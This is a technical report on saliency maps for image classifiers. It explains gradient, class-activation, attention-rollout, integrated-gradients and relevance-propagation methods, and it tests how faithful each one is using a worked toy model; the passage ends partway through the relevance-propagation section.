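# Saliency maps for single image predictions: how they select relevant regions, how far they can be trusted, and their use in choosing concepts to explain

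## What a saliency map is and what it is asked to show

In machine learning, a saliency map is a set of numbers, one for each pixel or region of a single image, meant to show how much each part mattered to one output of a vision model. Each number is called the attribution of its pixel or region. Software usually lays the numbers over the image as a heat map. A doctor might use one to see which area of an X-ray led a model to warn of pneumonia, and an engineer might use one to find out why a model mistook a dog for a wolf. Saliency maps have other names in the literature, and the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map" and "pixel attribution map" among them.

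The term "saliency map" comes from research on human vision. Itti and Koch (2001) trace it to a model of attention that Koch and Ullman proposed in 1985, in which the map encodes how conspicuous each location in the visual field is. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a computer system that combines image features at several scales into one such map and then attends to locations in order of decreasing saliency. A red balloon against a grey wall is salient in this older sense, which involves no classifier. In the newer sense, saliency is specific to a model and a class. The same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "bicycle", and retraining the model may change both. Records of where people look can therefore test only the older kind of map, since a classifier may rely on background that no person would glance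 at.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches a classifier as numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, amounts to 150,528 of them. The classifier passes these through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous ones, and ends with one number per class. This is the class score, or logit. A final step called softmax turns the scores S into probabilities P that add up to 1:

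P(c) = exp(S(c)) / sum of exp(S(k)) over all classes k

The difference between score and probability matters for explanation. Suppose a three-class model gives "dog" a score of 8, "cat" 6 and "car" 1. The probability of "dog" is then 88%. If the cat score drops to 4, the probability of "dog" rises to 98%, although the dog score has not changed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, encountered this effect when they generated artificial images to typify a class, so they used the score instead. They also used the score for their saliency maps, which were among the first for image classifiers. A map can also be made for a class other than the winning one, and *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points out that such a map can help to analyse what led to that classification.

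Many methods start from the gradient of the score, which is a list of slopes, one for every input number. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes as that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the score back to the pixels. Training uses the same algorithm to compute slopes for the network's weights and then adjusts those weights, but they stay fixed when computing a saliency map. Near a given image, the slopes w give a linear approximation of the score, S(image) ≈ w · image + b, where b is a constant. A deep network's score is highly nonlinear, so the approximation holds only for images very close to the original.

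How a network turns pixels into scores depends on its design. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each grid. The results for each grid of weights form another grid, called a feature map or channel. The network of Simonyan and colleagues had 64 channels in its first layer and 256 in each of the next four. Early channels tend to respond to edges and deeper ones to more complex patterns. A channel keeps the rough layout of the image, so a high value in it corresponds to a place in the image.

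The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into fixed-size square patches, converts each into a vector and adds information about its position. An image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16. Through self-attention, each patch's vector can then take in information from any other, however far apart the patches are, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. An extra vector, also included in the self-attention, collects the information used to compute the class scores.

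Unlike channels and patches, which are parts of the model, superpixels come from a separate algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, so their borders tend to follow visible edges. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the explanation method LIME, used superpixels because a person cannot make sense of thousands of separate weights. It represented an image as a list of ones and zeros, where 1 leaves a superpixel as it is and 0 greys it out. "Region" covers both superpixels and square patches.

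### One prediction or the whole model

A saliency map explains a single prediction. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) calls this local interpretability, as opposed to global interpretability, which concerns a model's behaviour across an entire dataset. Simonyan and colleagues offered both kinds of explanation. Each of their saliency maps applies to one photograph, while their artificial images show what raises a class score in general.

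Local and global explanations can't substitute for each other. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. Grass could raise the dog score for most images in a dataset but play no part in the prediction for a dog on a sofa. Someone who concludes from a single map that "the model ignores grass" is making a global claim from a local finding, and would need many more images to support it.

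### Three meanings of "mattered"

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, phrase the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" This can mean at least three things: how the score would respond to a slight change in a pixel, what share of the score each part contributed, or how the score would change if a part were absent.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate slight changes from shares with an example about money. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

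capital = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

An extra dollar in x₂ adds 10 dollars to the result and an extra dollar in x₁ adds only 1.05, so x₂ matters far more by slope. But if a person holds 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂, then x₁ contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars and x₂ contributes 10,000, so x₁ matters more by share. Both rankings are correct, but a person deciding where to put the next dollar needs the ranking by slope, while a person explaining where the money came from needs the ranking by share.

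A slope and a share have different units, as *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out. A slope is an amount of output per unit of input, while a share is an amount of output. The same paper illustrates the difference with the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). When both inputs are 0, the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, yet the output is 1 and all of it comes from cos(x₂). For this reason, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) considers plain gradients unsuitable for measuring a feature's effect on a single prediction.

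Removal is perhaps the most familiar of the three. Covert and colleagues connect it to subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which people judge a cause by imagining the same situation without it, and they found 26 explanation methods based on some version of the idea. In the investment example, removal and share give x₁ the same value, because without it the person loses exactly the 105,000 dollars it produced. The two measures differ once the inputs interact. Sarpong and Commey consider a model that multiplies two inputs, x₁ · x₂, with both equal to 1. The output is 1, and since the inputs play identical roles, an even split gives each a half. But setting either input to 0 reduces the output to 0, so by removal each is worth 1, and the two values add up to twice the output.

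Shares and removals also need something to compare the image with. A photograph has no natural blank, so removing a region means replacing it with something else, such as grey, a blur or an invented background. A share is a portion of the difference between the image's score and the score of a reference input, called the baseline. Different baselines can give different shares without either result being wrong. In the multiplication example, a baseline of (0, 0) leads to the even split, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all the credit to x₂, because only x₂ differs between that baseline and the input.

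Different methods serve these purposes: gradients and related methods for slight changes, contribution methods for shares, and occlusion methods, which hide parts of the image, for removal. Ancona and colleagues call slopes "local attribution" and shares "global attribution", but both describe a single prediction and are therefore local in Covert and colleagues' sense.

### Fidelity, plausibility and localisation

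Whatever a saliency map is meant to show, people can judge it by its fidelity, plausibility or localisation. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is agreement between the map and what the model actually uses. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language processing, distinguishes these two properties and notes that an explanation may have either without the other. Localisation is the overlap between the map and an area people have marked, such as an object or a tumour.

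Ribeiro and colleagues built a case in which a saliency map can have high fidelity but poor localisation and plausibility. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose, so it classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A map for that prediction which highlights the snow and misses the dog has high fidelity, because the classifier relies on snow. Its localisation is poor if the annotated region is the animal. A viewer who expects the model to rely on the animal may also find the map implausible and blame the method. That viewer would find a map of the husky's face more plausible, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

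Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%, though they had not trained on any object locations. Because a map might capture only the most distinctive part of an object, they first had to use colour to extend the highlighted areas. If a model recognises dogs by the muzzle, a faithful map will leave most of the dog unhighlighted, which is another reason not to treat overlap with the object as a measure of fidelity.

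Plausibility is harder to set aside, because looking at maps is the easiest way to judge them. Ancona and colleagues argue that this favours methods whose output matches the viewer's expectations over methods that reflect the network more closely. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which deals with models that combine images and text, stresses that even an objectively correct explanation is unfaithful if the model reached its answer in another way. Unfaithful explanations are more dangerous when the stakes are higher. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggests this may be the worst case.

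The researchers knew what the husky classifier used because they had arranged it, but usually nobody knows what a classifier used. *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, highlighted only the book's area. The method may have failed, or the network may have picked up something odd there, and the map alone is not enough to tell which. Researchers therefore measure fidelity through indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models and adds that the tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

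### A worked model

A model small enough to check by hand avoids this difficulty, since its formula is in plain view. Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with three regions: ears, muzzle and grass. Each input is the visibility of one region, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible), and the score for "dog" is

score = 6 · min(1, ears + muzzle) + 2 · grass

The term min(1, ears + muzzle) is the sum of the two visibilities, capped at 1. When all three regions are visible, the score is 6 + 2 = 8.

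| Visible parts of the head | Score with grass | Score without grass |
|---|---|---|
| Ears and muzzle | 8 | 6 |
| Ears only | 8 | 6 |
| Muzzle only | 8 | 6 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 |

Either the ears or the muzzle is enough for the full six points, and adding the other doesn't raise the score further. In the multiplication example, by contrast, each input contributed nothing without the other. The cap has a counterpart in real networks. *Saliency Maps* describes a unit whose output follows the sum of two inputs up to 1 and then stays flat. The grass is like the snow in the husky experiment. It isn't part of a dog, but it raises the score, so a faithful map has to show it.

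### Concepts

Even a faithful map shows only which places in the image matter. If it highlights the ears, the model may have responded to their pointed shape, to the texture of the fur or to a dark edge against the sky. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general limit of input attribution, which identifies the features that matter but not necessarily how the model uses them. Describing what the model found at a place requires concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" identifiable across different contexts, and they allow for concepts that have no human name. In explanations of images, the useful concepts are usually properties that people can name, such as "stripes" or "pointed ears". "Concept" can also refer to whatever inside the model responds to such a property, which may be a single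 channel or a direction, meaning a particular mixture of channels.

A network can represent hundreds or thousands of concepts, and a photograph of a dog on a lawn may also show a fence, a collar and some clouds. If an explanation listed everything the model detected, readers would struggle to find the few things that led to "dog". One could use a saliency map to shorten this list by keeping the regions with high attributions and naming only the concepts found there. This report calls that method the region filter. For the worked model, a good filter would keep ears, muzzle and grass and drop the clouds. If the map missed the grass, the explanation would wrongly imply that the model recognises dogs by their heads alone. Some concepts also aren't confined to one region. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a prediction that the presence or absence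 of superpixels cannot explain because the tint covers the whole picture.

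## Sensitivity maps from gradients and class activations

The plain gradient map measures how the class score would respond to a slight change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues take the three slopes that one backward pass gives for every pixel, one per colour, then drop the signs and keep the largest:

M(i, j) = max over colours c of |∂S / ∂I(i, j, c)|

A pixel with slopes of 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue gets the value 0.5, the largest absolute slope of the three. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 slopes, which are reduced to 50,176 map values, one per pixel.

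Dropping the signs hides whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that maps of ordinary photographs look clearer without the signs. They suggest that the sign often depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background would have negative slopes, while a white ball on a dark background would have positive ones. The sign is meaningful for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset. They also cap the highest 1% of values, because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black. A map's appearance therefore depends partly on display choices unrelated to the model.

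### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas that look meaningless to a viewer. The network may depend on those pixels, or the gradient at a single input may be a poor measure of importance. Smilkov and colleagues moved in tiny steps from a photograph to a copy with random noise added, too faint for a person to notice. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient values for a single pixel changed sharply.

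One reason is the ReLU, a function that many networks apply to the output of their layers. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. When a score depends on thousands of ReLUs, its slope has many such jumps, and ordinary training does not penalize them.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M for each noisy copy and averages the results:

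SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · sum of M(x + noise) over n copies

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They inspected 200 images and found the averaged maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps, which is evidence of plausibility rather than fidelity. They present their explanation of the noise in gradient maps as a conjecture. The averaged map also describes a neighbourhood of noisy images instead of the image itself. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some of those images have pixel values outside the valid range, which adds extra noise, and puts the proportion of this noise as high as 12.62%.

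### Saturation

The worked model shows a problem that remains even when the slopes are free of noise. With everything visible, ears and muzzle add up to 2, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either leaves the score at 8. The slopes are 0 for the ears, 0 for the muzzle and 2 for the grass. A gradient map would therefore highlight only the grass, although the head accounts for six of the eight points. This problem is called saturation, and it occurs when a feature has a large effect overall but small changes to it have none. If the muzzle were hidden and the ears only 30% visible, the slopes would be 6, 6 and 2, and the same model would rank the ears and muzzle above the grass.

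The map correctly shows how slight changes to the image would affect the "dog" score, but someone who reads it as an explanation of the prediction would conclude that the model relied on the grass. A region filter using this map would keep the grass and discard the dog's head.

SmoothGrad hardly helps here. Neither slope changes until the sum of ears and muzzle falls from 2 to below 1, and with 20% noise this happens in fewer than one in a thousand copies. Integrated gradients, covered in the next section, addresses saturation by averaging slopes along the whole path from a baseline to the image.

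Taking slopes of the probability instead of the score adds another kind of saturation. In course notes also titled *Saliency Maps*, Kris Sankaran warns that these slopes are close to zero when a model is confident. With two classes, the slope of the probability P equals P · (1 − P) times the slope of the difference between the scores. The factor P · (1 − P) is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only about 0.02 at 98%. It shrinks every pixel's slope equally, so rescaling a two-class map undoes the shrinking, but rescaling can't restore the ears and muzzle in the worked model because their slopes are exactly zero.

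### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Some methods produce cleaner maps by changing the rules of the backward pass. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a deconvolution method to show which pattern in an image caused a channel to respond. The method runs the network's operations in reverse, from the chosen activation down to the pixels. Max pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the method records where those values were and puts the signal back in the same places. It then sets negative signals to zero and applies the layer's weights in flipped form. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing the gradient, except at the ReLUs.

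The true gradient passes back through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass. Deconvolution ignores that input and passes the backward signal only where the signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced it after deconvolution failed to give sharp images of the higher layers of their network, which had no max pooling. The table shows what each rule passes back in the four possible cases.

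| Input to the ReLU | Signal coming back | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues note that neither altered rule gives a true gradient. The resulting numbers therefore don't measure how the score would respond to a slight change in the image. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out under guided backpropagation only if some path connects it to the output along which every ReLU is active and every slope is positive. Suppose a pixel weakens a unit that counts against "dog". The two negative slopes multiply to a positive one, so the pixel supports "dog". The true gradient includes this support, but guided backpropagation removes it.

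Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps that show details such as fur and whiskers, but they distinguish poorly between classes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that its maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical for a photograph of a cat and a dog. Smilkov and colleagues also judged it the worst of the methods they compared at telling two classes apart. Its maps barely change even when researchers randomise the network's weights, as a later section discusses.

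### Different slopes, same probabilities

Even exact slopes of the class score may reveal little about how a network classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from a property of softmax: adding the same number to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The number can differ from image to image, so it may be any function g of the pixels:

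new S(c) = S(c) + g(image), for every class c

The altered network still assigns every image the same probabilities, but the slopes of every score have changed by the slopes of g. In the worked model, subtracting 2 · grass from every class score changes the slopes for "dog" from (0, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 0). Adding 5 · clouds to every score would make the clouds look more important than anything else, even if they affected no probability.

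*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. A change near the end of the network made all the scores depend strongly on one corner of the last grid of activations. This badly distorted heat maps computed from the scores but left the probabilities, and heat maps computed from them, unchanged.

This shows that a network's classifications don't determine the slopes of its scores, but it takes deliberate tampering, so gradient maps of ordinary networks may still be right. Something other than the classifications must explain why those maps often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading a class score as a measure of how typical the image is of that class (formally, the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant). The slopes of a "dog" score would then point to changes that make the picture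 more typical of a dog, which need not involve the features that separate dogs from cats.

They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks whose implied model of typical images matched real images to varying degrees. A closer match made the gradient maps more structured and explanatory, and a looser match made them less so. In the main experiment, the closer match lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. The effect on the maps supports their interpretation, but it doesn't establish that ordinary training produces sensible maps for this reason.

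The trick doesn't change a map of the difference between two scores, such as "dog" minus "cat", because g cancels. But such a map explains only why the prediction is "dog" rather than "cat". The trick doesn't change the slopes of the probability either, but they mix evidence for "dog" with evidence against every other class.

### Class activation mapping

Class activation mapping, or CAM, stops at the last convolutional layer, where channels still keep the image's rough layout, instead of going back to the pixels. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, developed CAM for networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network averages each channel over all locations and then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let A(k, i, j) be the activation of channel k at location (i, j), w(k) the weight of that channel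 for the class, and Z the number of locations. Leaving out any constant term, the score is

S = sum over k of w(k) · [(1/Z) · sum over i, j of A(k, i, j)]

The order of the sums makes no difference, so the same score is also

S = (1/Z) · sum over i, j of [sum over k of w(k) · A(k, i, j)]

The inner sum in the second line is the map's value at location (i, j). For example, if a fur channel has weight 2 and a wheel channel has weight −1, a location where their activations are 3 and 1 has the value 2 · 3 − 1 · 1 = 5. The average of these values over all locations is the class score. CAM therefore shows how much each grid cell contributes to the score, rather than how the score responds to slight changes in each pixel.

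A network without global average pooling has to be rebuilt before class activation mapping can be used. Zhou and colleagues replaced the last layers of three well-known networks and trained them further on 1.3 million images, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. The maps apply to the rebuilt network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

The grid is also coarse. The last layer of GoogLeNet has 7 by 7 locations, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel-wide image. Zhou and colleagues removed some layers to get a 14 by 14 grid. The rebuilt network's localisation error fell from 49.34% to 43.00%, but its classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, producing smooth blobs that can look more precise than the grid is. Each cell also responds to a wider area than the square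 it covers, so the highlighted location is approximate.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) stress that no choice of weights can show detail finer than one cell. They combined maps from coarse and fine layers and checked whether the highest point fell on the annotated object. Combining the layers raised the hit rate by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but by only 1 point for the largest.

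### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the need to rebuild the network. Their method, Grad-CAM, replaces the weight of each channel with the average slope of the class score with respect to that channel:

α(k) = (1/Z) · sum over i, j of ∂S / ∂A(k, i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(sum over k of α(k) · A(k, i, j))

In a network with global average pooling, the slope is w(k)/Z at every location, so Grad-CAM matches the positive part of CAM up to a constant factor, which disappears when software rescales the map for display. Grad-CAM also works for networks with several fully connected layers and for networks that write captions or answer questions about images. The ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class.

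Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" highlight only the cat, and those for "boxer" highlight only the dog. On VGG-16, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had a localisation error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for plain gradient maps. Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. It shows the tiger cat's stripes and leaves out the dog, but guided backpropagation, which supplies the detail, doesn't compute true gradients.

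Saturation can also affect Grad-CAM, because its weights are slopes. Suppose the last layer of the model in the worked example has one channel each for ears, muzzle and grass, and each channel has an activation of 1 where its feature appears. The weights are again 0, 0 and 2, so the map highlights the grass and leaves the head blank.

### The HiResCAM objection

Grad-CAM gives each channel one weight for the whole image, which is reasonable only if the channel affects the score in the same way everywhere. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every channel at every location, so a blue texture could count towards "boat" at the bottom of an image and against it at the top. Draelos and Carin (2020) object in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that averaging the gradients across locations erases such differences.

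A single channel might have activations of 4 and 2 at two locations, with slopes of −1 and 3. If the score is linear in these activations, the locations contribute −1 · 4 = −4 and 3 · 2 = 6. Grad-CAM averages the slopes to (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 and produces the map (4, 2). The higher value is at the location that lowers the score, and the ReLU doesn't correct this because both values are positive.

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the slope at its own location before adding up the channels:

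HiResCAM(i, j) = sum over k of ∂S / ∂A(k, i, j) · A(k, i, j)

In the example, this gives the correct contributions of −4 and 6. Draelos and Carin prove that the map is exact when the method uses the network's last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows it. The slopes are then the weights of the fully connected layer, and the products are the terms that the network adds to get the score.

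| How the network ends | CAM | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling, then one fully connected layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact | Same map as CAM | Same map as CAM |
| One fully connected layer without pooling | Not available | No guarantee | Exact |
| Any other ending, such as several fully connected layers | Not available | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet therefore makes no difference. The guarantee also covers only the step from the last grid to the score, so it does not identify the exact pixels behind the activations. It does not apply to the worked model, because the cap makes the score nonlinear. HiResCAM would again give 0 for the head and 2 for the grass, although the score is 8.

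Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on networks that end in one fully connected layer without pooling. Crowd workers looked at 250 pairs of maps without knowing which method had made each map. For most classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, workers judged the Grad-CAM map more focused in 53% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 26%. Grad-CAM maps also overlapped slightly better with the outlines of objects on average. Grad-CAM therefore scored better on plausibility and localisation, even though it is less faithful than HiResCAM, which is provably exact for these networks.

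### Maps for vision transformers

Grad-CAM can be applied to a vision transformer, even though the last layer has no convolutional channels, because the method only requires a grid of numbers. In a common adaptation, the user discards the class token, an extra vector used for classification, and arranges the 196 patch vectors in their original 14 by 14 grid. Each component of the vectors then serves as a channel, and the Grad-CAM formula applies as before.

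The user still has to choose where in the network to take the vectors from. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six possible places within a single transformer layer. They reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or similar methods to vision transformers and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted the method. If the classifier reads only the class token, patch vectors taken after the last layer's attention step give no map, because they can no longer affect the class token and their slopes are all zero. Because of self-attention, a late patch vector may also contain much that came from elsewhere in the image. Wall and colleagues warn that deeper vectors, unlike convolutional channels, often no longer correspond to a particular place in the image.

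Other methods use the attention weights, which determine how much each vector draws on the others during self-attention. The weights for each vector add up to 1, and each layer has several attention heads that compute separate sets of weights in parallel. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) lists last-layer attention among common explanations for vision transformers. This method displays the class token's attention weights for the patches in the final layer.

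An attention map is not specific to any class. The network computes its attention weights before any class score, and all the scores come from the same class token, so the map is the same whether the class is "dog" or "bicycle". A patch can also receive a lot of attention without mattering to the class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes. The weight measures how much of a patch's vector enters the mixture, but not what the vector contains or how later steps use it.

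Attention in the last layer also refers to vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They average the heads in each layer to get a table of weights W. Half of each vector is then assumed to come from attention and half from its own previous value, because transformer layers add their output to their input. With I as the table in which every vector draws only on itself, the calculation is

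A(layer) = 0.5 · W(layer) + 0.5 · I

rollout = A(last layer) · … · A(first layer)

Suppose that in the first layer of a two-layer network, the ears patch gives 20% of its attention to itself and 80% to the grass, while all other vectors attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the ears patch, so last-layer attention assigns no weight to the grass. Under rollout, the ears vector after the first layer counts as 0.6 ears and 0.4 grass. Half of that reaches the class token, so the ears get 0.3, the grass gets 0.2, and the class token's own starting value gets the remaining 0.5.

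Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on language models, not images. In one test, a six-layer model predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a blank token and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. On a model that judges the sentiment of a text, they compared both methods with gradients instead of word replacement, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Rollout can therefore improve on raw attention and still be a poor guide. It treats the network as a chain of weighted averages and leaves out the nonlinear steps between attention layers.

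Rollout maps also aren't specific to a class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) credits rollout with closely tracking how the network routes information to the class token, but notes that the result doesn't depend on which class has the highest score. To make a map class-specific, the calculation has to use information from the class score. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, do this by passing relevance for a chosen class back through the attention layers and the connections that bypass them.

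Gradient-weighted rollout is a simpler method. It weights attention by the slopes of the chosen score before combining the layers, so links that matter more to "dog" count for more in the map for "dog". *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight each attention head, whereas plain rollout weights all heads equally. These methods can produce different maps for "dog" and "bicycle", but they also share the weaknesses of slopes. If the score is saturated, as it is for the ears and muzzle in the worked model, a link that carries important evidence can have a slope of zero and be missing from the map.

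## Contribution maps that share out the score

A contribution map gives each pixel or region a share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. In the worked model, the photograph scores 8 and a baseline with everything hidden scores 0, so there are 8 points to share out. A method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to exactly this difference. The slopes from the previous section (0, 0 and 2) account for only 2 of the 8 points.

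Completeness fixes the sum of the contributions but doesn't determine how to divide it. Giving all 8 points to the grass would also satisfy completeness, so each method needs a further principle for dividing them.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed following the score along a straight line from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, the images on this line are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. Their method, integrated gradients, averages each pixel's slope along the line and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel. For a baseline x′ and an image x, the attribution of pixel i is

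IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂S/∂x(i) at x′ + α · (x − x′) dα, for α from 0 to 1

In the worked model with an all-hidden baseline, every region has visibility α at each point on the line, so the visibilities of the ears and muzzle add up to 2α. This sum reaches the cap of 1 halfway along the line.

| Part of the line | Slope for ears | Slope for muzzle | Slope for grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 6 | 6 | 2 |
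| Second half | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Each region's visibility changes by 1, so the averages are also the attributions. The attributions add up to 8, and the head now gets its six points despite the saturation at the image itself.

For a real network, software replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced steps. In the worked model, five steps give slopes of 6, 6, 0, 0 and 0 for the ears, an average of 2.4. The three attributions then add up to 6.8, 15% short. With 25 steps, the total is 7.76, 3% short. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%, and they advise adding steps if the gap is larger. Checking the total reveals errors in the sum, but not whether the split is reasonable.

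"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies how it splits the score with axioms, after finding that experiments could not distinguish a faulty attribution method from a model that behaves oddly or from artefacts of altering the image.

| Axiom | Requirement | Consequence in the worked model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If image and baseline differ in one input and in score, that input gets a nonzero attribution | Ears get credit when only they are visible |
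| Implementation invariance | Networks with identical outputs for every input get identical attributions | The way a network computes the cap makes no difference |
| Dummy | An input that never affects the score gets 0 | Clouds get 0 |
| Linearity | The attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions | The head and grass terms can be explained separately |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable inputs with equal values get equal attributions | Ears and muzzle get the same share |

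Many paths from baseline to image satisfy completeness and the first four axioms. For example, revealing the ears, then the muzzle, then the grass could give them shares of 6, 0 and 2, while revealing the muzzle first gives 0, 6 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always respects symmetry, though that doesn't make it the best path for photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it often suboptimal, because coarse structure and fine noise can affect the slopes differently. It proposes a path that introduces the dominant structures first. A later section covers a theorem on the limits of methods that are both complete and linear.

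### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score inside the network and needs no path. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) treat the score as the relevance of the output unit and pass it back one layer at a time to the pixels. The total relevance in each layer should equal the score. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) compares this conservation to Kirchhoff's laws, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

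In the simplest rule, each unit j divides its relevance R(j) among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one sent forward. Unit i sent its activation times the connecting weight, x(i) · w(i, j), so it receives

R(i) = sum over j of [x(i) · w(i, j) / sum over h of x(h) · w(h, j)] · R(j)

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 4 from one input and −1 from another. The inputs then get relevances of 8 and −2, which still add up to 6.

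Conservation alone doesn't guarantee a sensible map, as Bach and colleagues show with a rule that preserves the total but gives every input the same sign as the score. Evidence against "dog" would then look like evidence for it. The result can also depend on how the network computes its score. Here are two ways to build the cap in the worked model from ReLUs:

min(1, ears + muzzle) = ReLU(ears + muzzle) − ReLU(ears + muzzle − 1)

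min(1, ears + muzzle) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ears − muzzle)

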